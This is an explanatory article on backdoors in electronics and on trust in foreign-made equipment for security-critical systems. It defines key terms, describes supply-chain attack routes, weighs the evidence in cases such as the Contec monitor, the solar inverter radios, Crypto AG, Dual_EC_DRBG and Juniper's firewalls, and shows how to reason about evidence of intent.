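# Backdoors in Consumer Electronics and Trust in Foreign-Made Technology for Security-Critical Systems

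## What a backdoor is and why buyers depend on suppliers

A backdoor is a way to access or control an electronic product that someone deliberately built in or left in place without telling the owner. Backdoors can be in a device's software, its chips or the online services it relies on. They matter to governments because armed forces, power grids and telephone networks run on electronics from suppliers that the operators do not control, many of them foreign. These systems are security-critical, meaning that their failure or compromise would endanger lives, defence or essential services.

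In *The Huawei and Snowden Questions*, a book on whether buyers can verify equipment from a supplier they distrust, Olav Lysne (2018) dates the international dispute to around 2010, when Chinese equipment was spreading through critical infrastructure in the West and several governments shut the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE out of parts of their networks. The list of suspect products has since grown. In September 2025 the Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB (2025), named internet cameras, solar inverters, smart meters, electric cars and large language models as examples of products that may send data to China or take commands from there.

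### One router, five terms

Suppose a home router, the box that connects a household's devices to the internet, has three features. Its firmware, the stored software that starts a device and runs its hardware, contains a hard-coded password that is the same in every unit sold and that the owner cannot change. The maker's technicians can reach the router from outside through a maintenance login. The router also has an update channel, through which it downloads new firmware from the maker's server and installs it overnight.

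The hard-coded password is a vulnerability, which is a flaw that allows misuse, whether or not anyone intended it. It is also a backdoor if the maker knows about it and ships the router anyway without disclosing it. If a programmer added the password for testing and forgot to remove it, it is only a vulnerability, though an intruder who learns it can get in just as easily.

Official definitions differ on whether a backdoor must be intentional. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a backdoor as an "undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system", which would include a forgotten test password. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces a narrower definition from a US commission on cyber policy, which requires an "intentionally designed vulnerability". The narrower definition is more useful to a buyer because a patch can fix a mistake, but a maker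 who kept a secret password is a reason to change suppliers.

An investigator can sometimes tell from the code whether a backdoor was intentional. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors* (2018), divide every backdoor into four parts: a source of input, a trigger (the input or condition that activates the hidden behaviour), a payload that takes the intruder to a privileged state, and the privileged state itself. They call a backdoor intentional if the code leads explicitly from trigger to payload, as when a program compares the typed password with a secret one and skips the normal check if they match. Other ways in depend on a programming error, such as a failure to limit the length of an input, and the code alone doesn't show whether someone planted the error. They call such a case a deniable backdoor if something outside the code points to intent, and an accidental vulnerability if nothing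 does. They applied this scheme to eleven real backdoors, many of them in routers, and found none deniable.

That verdict goes a little further than the evidence. An explicit password check proves that somebody wrote it, but not that the company decided to ship it. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated backdoor detection, gives forgotten debugging access as its example of an unintentional backdoor.

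A maintenance login is an ordinary feature if the manual describes it and the owner can switch it off. If the maker can use it to reach the device and has not told buyers, it is undisclosed remote access, which an investigator can establish without knowing why the login exists. Calling it a backdoor also requires an argument about intent. *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) proposes a test with three conditions, all of which must be met: the mechanism subverts the purposes that the maker disclosed, it runs without the owner's consent, and someone undisclosed controls it. One of Zdziarski's examples is a router whose undocumented maintenance password bypasses the administrator's list of users. A harder case is a diagnostic service that bypassed the encryption of backups, which Apple ran on millions of its mobile devices without telling users. Zdziarski found that users had not consented and considered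 the access undisclosed, but he left the question of intent open because the bypass could have been bad engineering.

The update channel is a different case, because the owner knows about it and wants it. By Zdziarski's test, it is not a backdoor as long as it delivers what the maker promised. It does not become one when a criminal hijacks it, although the owner is no better off than if it were one. It does become one if a government secretly orders the maker to send spyware through it, even if nothing in the router itself changes.

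The same channel can serve as a kill switch, a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a product remotely. The maker can do this by sending firmware that does not start. A kill switch is a backdoor if it is hidden from the buyer, but not if the buyer knows about it, as with a remote lock for stolen phones.

The fifth term, hardware trojan, means a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Lysne describes a demonstration in which researchers added only 1,341 logic gates (basic switching circuits) to a chip. The added gates checked a number in each arriving data packet. When the number matched, they installed the packet's contents as new firmware, which gave a chosen username full control of the system. Replacing all the software in a router with such a chip would not remove the trojan.

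### The layers of a device and who can reach them

The router is a stack of layers, often from different suppliers. The table simplifies Lysne's account, with the maker's servers on top.

| Layer | What it does in the router | What a dishonest supplier could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Processes and moves the data | Add secret instructions, or a circuit that destroys itself on a chosen signal |
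| Firmware | Starts the router and governs how its hardware behaves | Alter that behaviour after the sale |
| Operating system | Keeps programs apart and enforces the security rules | Copy data, or stop the whole device |
| Application | Shows the owner the settings page | Leak whatever the page can read |
| Cloud service | Stores data and runs remote management from the maker's servers | Collect data from, or send commands to, many routers at once |

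The security of each layer depends on the layers beneath it. Encryption software, for instance, protects nothing if the chip it runs on leaks the keys. The maker of an application can do the least harm, because a sound operating system limits the program to what its user is allowed to see. The maker of the chip can do much more, and a backdoor is easier to hide when there is so much to inspect. Lysne's example of a server processor has 7.2 billion transistors, and he puts most versions of Windows at tens of millions of lines of code. A router is simpler, but its firmware often comes without the source code, the version that programmers write and can read.

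Four parties can put a backdoor into these layers. The designer can write it in, or bring it in unknowingly with somebody else's component or tool. In 2015 attackers uploaded an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone applications, to a Chinese file-sharing service. Developers downloaded it, built their applications with it and unknowingly put infected programs into Apple's App Store. Lysne concludes that a company could plant a backdoor through its tools while almost none of its engineers knew.

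The manufacturer can add circuits on the production line or load infected firmware at the factory. An attacker can also intercept a product on its way to the customer and alter it, as the US National Security Agency did with Cisco equipment. This is called interdiction. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), part of a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists interdiction alongside tampering with development tools, factory images and update systems.

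Buyers also depend on a last party, whoever signs the updates. A well-designed router accepts new firmware only with a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of the maker's secret key can produce. The signature proves who approved the update, but not what the update does. Anyone who holds the key, steals it or can give orders to its holder has power over every router of that model, whereas someone who intercepts shipments has to handle the routers physically. MITRE notes that attackers who work through updates may send malicious software to many customers and then follow up only with the few they care about.

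### Why the supplier's power outlasts the sale

A buyer could judge an axe by looking at it. Lysne argues that even fifty years ago, an owner could take a machine apart and would probably find anything malicious inside. He gives three reasons why electronics are different.

Customers cannot see most of what the electronics in a product do. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with electronics that cut emissions whenever they detected a test. Investigators caught the company by measuring how the engines behaved, without analysing the chip that controlled them. Most hidden functions do not have an external effect that is as easy to measure.

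Electronics also keep changing after the sale. Updates close security holes, so a careful owner installs them promptly, but each one can also alter what the product does. An inspection at purchase therefore doesn't cover later versions. A supplier that has been honest for twenty years can come under new owners, new managers or a new government at home, and that change then affects everything it has sold under a support agreement. Lysne therefore rejects the common advice to build trust through long relationships with suppliers. A long relationship may well be evidence of good service, but it increases the buyer's exposure.

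The last reason buyers depend on suppliers is the network connection, which lets the maker receive information from the product and operate it remotely. NÚKIB says suppliers can significantly influence how critical infrastructure systems run because these systems increasingly depend on cloud storage and on connections for remote operation and updates.

Ordinary security products are little help here, because their designers assumed that maker and buyer were on the same side against an outsider. A firewall is meant to keep malicious software out, so it doesn't help if the software was already in the device when it was bought. Integrity checks compare a device's software with a copy the maker supplies as clean, so a backdoor that was there from the start is in both, and the check finds no difference. *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection*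 (2020) states that integrity measurement can detect a backdoor that malware adds to a running device, but that one introduced during development is hard to tell from a legitimate function. Security chips that check the rest of a system don't remove the dependence on suppliers, because the buyer must then trust whoever made the chip.

A buyer who compares a router with others of the same model may discover that someone intercepted and altered a single shipment, but will not discover a backdoor that the designer put in every unit. Mathematical proofs also show that no program can detect all malicious code without error.

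Huawei tried to answer its critics by making its products visibly secure. Lysne thinks this missed the point, because a product that keeps out every outside attacker could still give its supplier secret access.

### How household goods reach armies and power grids

This problem affects commercial electronics as well as specialised military equipment. Weapons makers buy many of their chips from commercial lines because military orders are too small to support separate production of most parts. In 2008 the FBI reported about 3,500 counterfeit Cisco network components in the United States, some of them in military and government systems. A counterfeit is not a backdoor, but the buyers of these components did not know where their equipment came from.

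The best-known story about a chip in a weapon remains unproven. In September 2007 Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and the Syrian radar apparently failed at the critical time. An alleged leak from a US defence contractor later suggested that a European chip maker had built a kill switch into its products. Lysne acknowledges the lack of real proof but takes the story seriously, because the Syrians would have had little chance of finding such a switch beforehand.

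Both armies in the war in Ukraine have used Chinese-made civilian camera drones for reconnaissance and to drop small explosives. Soldiers who fly these drones depend on firmware and an app that the maker wrote for hobbyists and photographers.

An intruder who takes over a home router gains an address inside the target country, so attacks from it look like an ordinary subscriber's traffic. *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a network of hijacked devices, most of them in the United States, linked to the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon. Its operators use it to scan for newly disclosed vulnerabilities within hours of their publication. *Russian hackers exploiting vulnerable internet routers, NSA warns* (Betz, 2026) reports that US agencies warned in July 2026 that Russian state hackers were using vulnerable routers to get into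 business and critical-infrastructure networks. According to *Russian State Hackers Target Vulnerable Routers Worldwide* (Maundrill, 2026), agencies from twelve countries joined the warning, and the hackers were exploiting weak credentials for SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment remotely. This method needs no help from the router's maker, so even a router from the most trusted supplier is vulnerable if its owner secures it poorly.

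### What buyers fear, and from which country

A buyer who distrusts a supplier may fear spying, sabotage or denial of supply. In spying, the product passes information to someone who should not have it. In sabotage, it fails or misbehaves at a moment someone else chooses. In denial of supply, the maker or its government stops updates, spare parts, cloud service or sales. Denial of supply needs no hidden function, so even a perfect inspection of the product would not reduce that risk.

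People who defend foreign suppliers often argue that a company caught cheating would ruin itself. Lysne tests this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory model in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both would do better by cooperating. When the same players meet repeatedly, fear of retaliation can keep them honest. That fits a phone maker tempted to steal bank details, because customers would notice and go elsewhere. It fits sabotage badly, because a state that shuts down an enemy's power grid in a war needs to do so only once and does not care about losing future sales. It also fits spying badly, since a victim who never finds out cannot retaliate. Exposure is also less ruinous than these defenders assume, as Volkswagen's survival after its emissions scandal shows.

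It is not always clear what makes a product foreign. Its country of origin may be where it was designed, where it was made, where its supplier is based, or where its updates are signed, and for one router these can be four different countries. The factory's location matters most for a hardware trojan, the supplier's home country for secret legal orders, and the place that controls the updates for sabotage years after the sale. Excluding a country altogether is harder still, since Lysne finds that almost all modern electronic equipment has at least one part designed or made in China.

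NÚKIB's *Warning* (2025) defines the threat as the transfer of data to China, Hong Kong or Macau, or to entities based there, and the remote administration of equipment from those territories or by such entities. Operators under the Czech cyber security law must take this threat into account in their risk analyses, but the warning does not ban the equipment. The definition does not depend on where equipment is made, so it covers a router assembled in Poland if a company in Hong Kong administers it, but not one made in Shenzhen if only a Czech firm administers it and it sends no data to China.

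## How to weigh a report that a product has a backdoor

NÚKIB did not need to find a backdoor to issue its warning, but most public disputes start with a claim that a particular radar, server or hospital monitor contains one. Such a claim may rest on a single anonymous conversation or on code that anyone can read, and headlines use the word "backdoor" for both. A five-step scale makes these reports easier to compare.

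| Step | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anonymous allegation | Somebody believes the claim, or wants others to | Whether the backdoor exists at all |
| 2. Unexplained component or traffic | The product differs from its documents | Whether the part works, what it is for and who put it there |
| 3. Access that others can reproduce | Anyone who knows the method can get in | Whether anybody meant it to be possible |
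| 4. Proof of intent | Somebody built or kept the way in on purpose | Who gave the order, for what purpose, and whether anyone has used it |
| 5. Proof of use | Somebody has got in | Whether the maker had any part in it |

Evidence that someone used a flaw to break in doesn't prove that the manufacturer put it there on purpose. Intruders often exploit accidental flaws, like the Russian hackers who entered routers through weak credentials. Buyers also don't need the strongest level of evidence before they act. A hospital has reason enough to unplug a device if the unauthorized access can be reproduced, whoever is to blame. Proof of intent matters more for deciding whether to keep buying from the supplier.

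### Two allegations with nothing to examine

The story of a kill switch in Syrian radar has never been supported by more than anonymous allegations. In *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, Adee (2008) describes how bloggers first attributed the radar's failure during the Israeli raid of 2007 to electronic warfare, then speculated that commercial microprocessors in the radar contained a backdoor triggered by a preprogrammed code. A US defence contractor, speaking anonymously to IEEE Spectrum, claimed that a European chip maker had built a kill switch into its microprocessors. The contractor said French defence firms had used the chips so that France could disable equipment that fell into hostile hands.

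The magazine could not confirm the account. Even if the contractor was right about the chips, someone would have to show that the Syrian radar contained them and that Israel knew the code. Early accounts of the raid credited jamming, which could also have blinded the radar. The contractor did not name the chip maker, so nobody could test the chips or ask the company to confirm or deny the claim.

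Bloomberg Businessweek made a much more specific allegation in October 2018, that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on the motherboards (main circuit boards) of servers from the Californian company Supermicro, and that Apple and Amazon were among the victims. According to SiliconANGLE's (2018) summary of the story, Amazon had hired an outside firm to check the servers of Elemental Technologies, a video company it bought in 2015. The firm reportedly found a microchip, not much bigger than a grain of rice, that was not part of the board's design. Fox News' *Officials sound alarm over China's long-term strategy* adds that, according to Bloomberg, the planted components included code that made the machines accept software changes and connect to outside computers.

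Supermicro (2018) said on the day Bloomberg published its story that it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer had reported one. Amazon said it had found no evidence of malicious chips or altered hardware. Apple's head of information security wrote to two congressional committees that the company scanned continuously for this kind of outbound traffic and had never found any, according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies, as CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reported.

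The Supermicro story also remains an allegation, mainly because no altered motherboard has surfaced for outsiders to examine. Anyone who had one could photograph it, X-ray it and compare it with the design files. The denials are weaker evidence, since companies have reasons to deny an embarrassing breach and the agencies' wording does not mean that they had taken any servers apart. Still, the denials were detailed, and Apple put its own in writing to legislators. The attack is technically feasible, but it is feasible on any maker's boards, so this does not show that Supermicro's were altered.

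### Radios in solar inverters

Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the form that the grid uses, and most of them come from China. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts who take grid equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of its two anonymous sources said that experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Inverters normally have a remote connection for maintenance, which utilities protect with a firewall. A hidden cellular radio would give an intruder a way around that firewall. The Watch, a magazine for US military readers, reprinted the Reuters story.

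The sources would not name a manufacturer or say how many devices they had found, and Reuters could not establish how many products the experts had examined. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the radios are common. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that manufacturers often failed to document functions and that the functionality "may not have malicious intent". In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for credible named sources.

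Several later documents look like confirmation but may not add independent evidence. In August 2025 the US Federal Highway Administration warned of undocumented cellular radios in "certain foreign-manufactured" inverters and battery systems, according to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). The transport department then explained that the warning summarised public and unclassified reporting. pv magazine quoted a critic who objected that the warning still did not make clear which equipment was suspect.

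In January 2026 the US rail regulator, the FRA, issued *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026), which relies on the Reuters story and describes an Energy Department report as corroboration. That report, Idaho National Laboratory's *Battery Energy Storage Systems Report* (2024), predates the Reuters story by six months, and the rail alert does not identify the device or maker that supposedly confirms the story. Many of these official documents may therefore rest on the same few examinations. In May 2025, however, the Danish industry group Green Power Denmark reported a separate find of unexplained components in imported energy equipment.

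An undocumented radio can also have an innocent explanation. Kate Johnson of Dragos, an industrial security firm, told Lemos in *Undocumented Radios Found in Solar-Powered Devices* that many equipment makers buy parts with cellular modems they never intend to use. An idle modem can still help an attacker, especially if the owner doesn't know it is there. To distinguish an idle part from a working channel, investigators would have to publish the model and say whether the radio has power, an antenna and a SIM card, whether the firmware contains software to run it, and what it contacts.

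The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "the distortion and smear" of China's energy industry but did not address any particular device. No manufacturer could offer a technical rebuttal because no model was named. The evidence so far is an unexplained component, and outsiders have only officials' word that it exists. DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

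The potential for serious damage can justify precautions even when the evidence is weak, but it does not make it more likely that somebody installed the radios for sabotage. Experts told Reuters that control over 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption to European electricity supplies, and the European Solar Manufacturing Council put the solar capacity linked to Chinese-made inverters at more than 200 gigawatts. As a precaution, the US government banned foreign-produced inverters in July 2026 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*).

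### A patient monitor that two teams took apart

The evidence about the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made bedside monitor for vital signs, is much better because two teams analysed its software and published their findings. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), a fact sheet from the US cyber security agency, describes a routine that turns on the monitor's network port, even if the hospital has left it off. The routine then opens a shared folder at an internet address that is fixed in the code and that public records assign to a university. If the folder contains a file called "monitor", the device copies everything in the folder over its own programs, without checking where the files came from or recording what it replaced.

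The monitor also sends patient data to the same address after it starts up. CISA confirmed this on a simulated network with a fake patient and real sensors. The agency judged it very unlikely that the copying routine was a clumsy way of installing updates, because the routine does not verify files or track versions. Makers also usually refer to an update server by name, but this code uses a numeric address.

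The security firm Claroty bought a monitor, removed its memory chip and found the same routine, but interpreted it differently. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* explains that the supposedly hidden address appears in the operator's manual. Contec and its resellers told hospitals to assign that address to the central computer that collects the readings on their own network. In a hospital that followed the instructions, data and updates would stay on that network. Contec mistakenly chose an address on the public internet instead of one from the ranges reserved for private networks, so a monitor on a differently configured network tries to reach the university. Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button while the device was booting, and it found no file server at the university's address.

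CISA's revised advisory from February 2025, *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, credits Claroty with reporting the button-press route as a further flaw and still labels both routes "hidden functionality". It also states that the original routine runs when somebody tries to update the device from the user menu. Claroty had missed this way to start an update, but it supports the firm's main conclusion, because a routine that fetches new programs when the user asks for an update is probably an update routine, however badly designed.

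Claroty's argument also has a gap, because the manual passages it cites disclose the address but not that whoever controls it can replace the monitor's software. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) uses "backdoor" to mean hidden functionality that users are not told about and that can let intruders past security controls. The overwriting could meet that definition even if nobody at Contec meant any harm. TechRadar's *Patient monitors may have some worrying security flaws* mentions that the same address turned up in a pregnancy monitor from another Chinese manufacturer, which fits a copied default setting at least as well as a coordinated plan.

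Nobody disputes that the monitor is dangerous. Claroty had already shown at a conference in 2022 that an attacker who impersonates the fixed address can take full control of the device, fake a patient's vital signs or lock the monitor with ransomware. The evidence therefore establishes reproducible access, but it doesn't prove intent or use. The manual and the menu both suggest carelessness. CISA saw the monitor try to contact the university but saw no communication between the two, and neither agency knew of an attack on a hospital.

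Contec did not respond to The Record's request for comment (*FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor*). In a letter to the FDA, US senator Tom Cotton dates the agency's recall of the monitor to May 2025 and calls for a review of older Chinese-made devices as well (Cotton, 2026). In July 2025 the FDA announced a patch from Contec that removes the monitor's networking. Florida's attorney general accuses Contec of concealing serious security problems (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Issues Subpoenas to Companies Selling Medical Devices*, 2025), but a subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't support the accusation.

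### A hidden function in an American chip

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer configures after buying it. The American firm Actel developed it, and another American firm, Microsemi, later bought Actel. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* that the chip had undocumented functions behind its JTAG port, which engineers use for testing. A secret key unlocked these functions and gave access to the customer's configuration. Skorobogatov and Woods extracted the key with their own scanning technique, pipeline emission analysis, and stressed that the backdoor was in the silicon, not in firmware loaded onto the chip.

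Circuits that respond to their own secret key are not added by accident, as a forgotten test password can be. This evidence therefore comes closer to proof of intent than anything about the Contec monitor, but the designers' purpose is disputed. Chip makers routinely build in functions for factory tests, and Microsemi, in a public response on 31 May 2012, denied having designed any feature to get around its customers' security. The researchers published a reply.

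The researchers reported that the function works on chips sold to customers. If so, it is a backdoor, even if its designers intended it only for testing, because they built it deliberately and did not tell buyers. Showing that they had a hostile purpose, or that anyone has used the backdoor, would require further evidence.

Many people first heard of the chip as a case of Chinese sabotage. An early draft of the paper became public by accident on 28 May 2012. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) quoted an announcement that described an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". Readers combined the two phrases and inferred that a Chinese manufacturer had inserted the backdoor. Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* treats this story as a rumour that the draft set off. The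 published paper identifies the chips as Actel's and Microsemi's, and a test function in the design suggests that the designer was responsible, wherever the chips were made.

### Why people draw different conclusions from one finding

CISA and Claroty disagreed about how to interpret a piece of code. People can also agree on every technical detail and still disagree about the product because they already had different opinions of the supplier. The following calculation illustrates this, using only invented numbers.

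Suppose that 1 product in 1,000 has a deliberate backdoor, and that a hard-coded password appears in 90% of those products and in 5% of the rest, where a programmer forgot to remove it. Out of 100,000 products, 100 have a deliberate backdoor, and 90 of these contain such a password. So do 4,995 of the other 99,900. If an inspector finds a hard-coded password in a product, the probability that the product has a deliberate backdoor is therefore 90 out of 5,085, or about 1.8%.

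A second inspector trusts this supplier less and starts from a 1 in 20 chance that a product has a backdoor. Out of 100,000 products, 5,000 would have a backdoor. The password would be in 4,500 of these and in 4,750 of the 95,000 products without a backdoor. The probability that a product containing the password has a backdoor is therefore 4,500 out of 9,250, or about 49%.

Both inspectors have applied Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, it is:

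odds after the finding = odds before the finding × (rate in backdoored products ÷ rate in honest products)

The fraction here is 90% ÷ 5%, or 18. The first inspector's odds go from 1:999 to 18:999 and the second's from 1:19 to 18:19. Neither has made a mistake, and examining the password again will not settle their disagreement. They have to argue about the starting figure, which might reflect a supplier's past conduct or the powers its government has over it. Someone who starts at 1 in 20 for a Chinese router should be able to say what figure they would use for an American one, and why.

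Stronger evidence brings the two inspectors' estimates closer together. Suppose they find a login that opens only after a secret sequence of network messages, and that such logins also appear in 90% of backdoored products but in only 1 in 10,000 honest ones. The first inspector should then put the probability of a backdoor at about 90%, and the second at 99.8%.

Weak evidence can also add up, but only if the pieces are independent. Three forgotten passwords would raise the first inspector's estimate to about 85% if each counted separately, but the second and third add little if one careless team left all three. Likewise, ten articles about radios in inverters count as one piece of evidence if they all rely on the same two sources.

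### Flaws that look like accidents

A deliberate attacker has good reason to choose a flaw that looks like a mistake. Failing to check the length of an input is a common honest error, so it is easier to explain than a secret password. The maker can apologise, issue a patch and keep its customers. An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service can also plant such a flaw without the company knowing. CISA similarly says that if the routine in the Contec monitor is a backdoor, its use of an IP address offers some deniability, because a domain name would have left a registration record.

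That Thomas and Francillon found no deniable backdoors is only weak reassurance, since investigators would normally file a successful one under accidental vulnerabilities.

Buyers should not count every flaw as a backdoor. The more closely a planted flaw resembles an ordinary one, the less they can infer about intent from finding it. Suppose a missing length check turns up in 60% of backdoored products and in 60% of honest ones. The fraction in the formula is then 1, and an inspector who initially put the probability of a backdoor at 1 in 1,000 should keep that estimate after finding the flaw.

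A security flaw is not enough to show that a supplier planted a backdoor, because all large programs contain flaws. Anyone who assumes otherwise will end up condemning every supplier. No inspection could change their mind, since they would take a crude flaw as malice, a subtle one as cunning and a clean result as better concealment. For example, the poor code that British inspectors found in Huawei's equipment is a good reason to expect break-ins but is not in itself a sign of intent.

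Evidence from outside the flaw can show whether it was deliberate or a mistake. Development records may show who wrote the code and what they were asked to do, and internal messages may show that managers knew about a flaw and shipped it anyway. A maker's response to a report is harder to interpret. In December 2024, after a researcher had reported problems with the CMS8000, Contec sent CISA a trial patch that left the network port off at startup. The disputed routine was still there and turned the port back on. A company might send such a patch to protect a backdoor, or because it did not understand its own code.

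## Backdoors traced to the United States and its allies

For several American, European and Israeli products, leaked intelligence histories and public admissions by the people responsible provide evidence of intent, so it does not have to come from the code. The table lists eight of the best-documented cases. Its last column uses the five-step scale, where 4 means proof of intent and 5 means proof of use.

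| Case | Period | How it became public | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG cipher machines | Under CIA ownership, 1970 to 2018 | Leaked CIA and German histories | 5 |
| NSA interdiction of network equipment | Described in a 2010 document | Leaked NSA documents | 5 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG random-number standard | 2006 to 2014 | Academic analysis, then leaked NSA documents | 4 |
| Altered Juniper firewalls | 2012 to 2015 | The maker's own code review, then academic analysis | 4 |
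| TEA1 radio cipher | 1990s to today | Independent researchers, then an official admission | 4 |
| GEA-1 mobile data cipher | From 1998 | An anonymous source, academic analysis, then an official admission | 4 |
| Anom phones | Until 2021 | Official announcement | 5 |
| Exploding pagers | 2024 | The explosions, then an official admission | 5 |

No buyer exposed any of these eight backdoors by inspecting the product. Some buyers may have found one and kept quiet, because a government that knows who is reading its messages can use them to mislead the eavesdropper. Others became suspicious but accepted the seller's explanation or ran a test that could not have found the problem.

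### A cipher company owned by two spy agencies

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. About 120 countries bought from it, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to Daily Sabah (2020). Gizmodo reports that the company made a deal with the CIA in 1951. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned half of the company each from 12 June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from 30 June 1994.

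The agencies rigged the encryption so that messages looked properly scrambled, but an analyst who knew the design could recover the text with far less work than the customer believed. Most employees did not know who owned the company, and one nearly spoiled the operation. According to the CIA's own history, which the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained, Syrian messages suddenly became unreadable in 1977, apparently because an engineer had repaired the machines in Damascus. The chief executive, who knew the secret, dismissed him. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines were compromised. The company blamed an outdated voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying from it.

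The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected, correctly but without proof, that it had ties to the West.

Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, and press reports that the company's machines were rigged followed. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) therefore described the rigging as old news and only the classified documents as new. The documents were a CIA history from 2004 and a German oral history from 2008. The agencies were proud of their success, so their accounts may exaggerate how many encrypted messages they could read, but there is little reason to doubt that they owned the company.

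Switzerland's neutrality made Crypto AG an attractive supplier, but it didn't protect the company's customers. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company and had benefited from sharing information with them, SecurityWeek reported. The current ministers learned of it only in autumn 2019, according to Swissinfo, so before then they could have unknowingly given buyers false assurances about the company. In its report, published by the Swiss Parliament (2021), the inquiry criticises the service for playing down the affair even in 2019.

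### Parcels opened on the way to the customer

Interdiction does not require the manufacturer's cooperation. The best evidence for it comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013. An internal NSA article from 2010, reproduced in Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide* (2014), describes how staff diverted shipments of routers and servers to a secret location, installed implants that would connect back to the agency, repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph shows workers opening a Cisco box.

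The article, which comes from the NSA's own files, also shows that the agency used altered equipment successfully. The NSA altered equipment on its way to Syria's state telecommunications company, and several months later the equipment connected to the agency. The NSA then discovered that it had access to the country's mobile network as well as its internet backbone.

The documents do not show that Cisco knew. Its chief executive, John Chambers, protested to President Obama in May 2014, and the company later offered to ship equipment for sensitive customers to addresses that did not reveal the buyer. An NSA catalogue that Der Spiegel published in December 2013 lists implants for Cisco, Juniper and Huawei equipment, so a customer who bought Chinese equipment to avoid American spying was still a possible target.

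### A random-number standard and the firewalls that used it

Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody else can predict. Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating them, and NIST adopted it as a US standard in 2006 with constants from the NSA. The constants are two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering that number from the result is practically impossible.

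In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s and does two things in each round:

output = x(sQ)

next secret number = x(sP)

Here x(…) means the first coordinate of a point. Suppose whoever chose the constants knows a number d such that P = dQ. A single output reveals the point sQ, apart from its sign, which makes no difference. Multiplying that point by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, whose first coordinate is the next secret number, and that number determines every later output. The real standard drops 16 bits of each output, so a listener must also try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

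Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. They could not tell whether anyone knew d, and testing the outputs would not have revealed it. In 2013 newspapers described Snowden documents that referred to a backdoor in the standard. According to *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016), NIST then withdrew its recommendation and acknowledged that the origin of the default points had not been described. The evidence that the backdoor was intentional is strong, but it rests on press accounts of leaked documents because nobody has published d. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) still calls the NSA's backdoor "alleged".

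Intelligence officials call a weakness of this kind NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Outsiders can know exactly how it works and still be unable to use it without d. Events at Juniper Networks, an American maker of firewalls, revealed what that reasoning left out:

1. In 2008 Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. It used its own value of Q and said that a second generator would process the output, so that no outsider would see it in raw form.
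2. A programming error skipped the second generator. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, also found that the same version of ScreenOS had lengthened a random number that firewalls send unencrypted when they set up a private connection. It was now long enough for the attack.
3. In 2012 intruders who had reached Juniper's source code replaced its Q with another. Anyone who knew the d that matched the new Q could now record traffic between firewalls and decrypt it, without touching either firewall.
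4. Juniper built the altered code into its official releases, and customers installed it as an ordinary update.
5. In December 2015 the company found unauthorised code in an internal review and announced it. Cryptographers outside the company quickly connected the changed value with Dual_EC_DRBG, in exchanges that ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) preserves.

The intruders replaced one constant, Q, and could then use the surrounding code as their own backdoor without learning the NSA's secret number or breaking any mathematics. This would have worked even if Juniper had generated its original Q honestly and nobody had known the matching d. A backdoor that needs a secret key therefore stays exclusive to the key's holder only if nobody else can change the stored constant.

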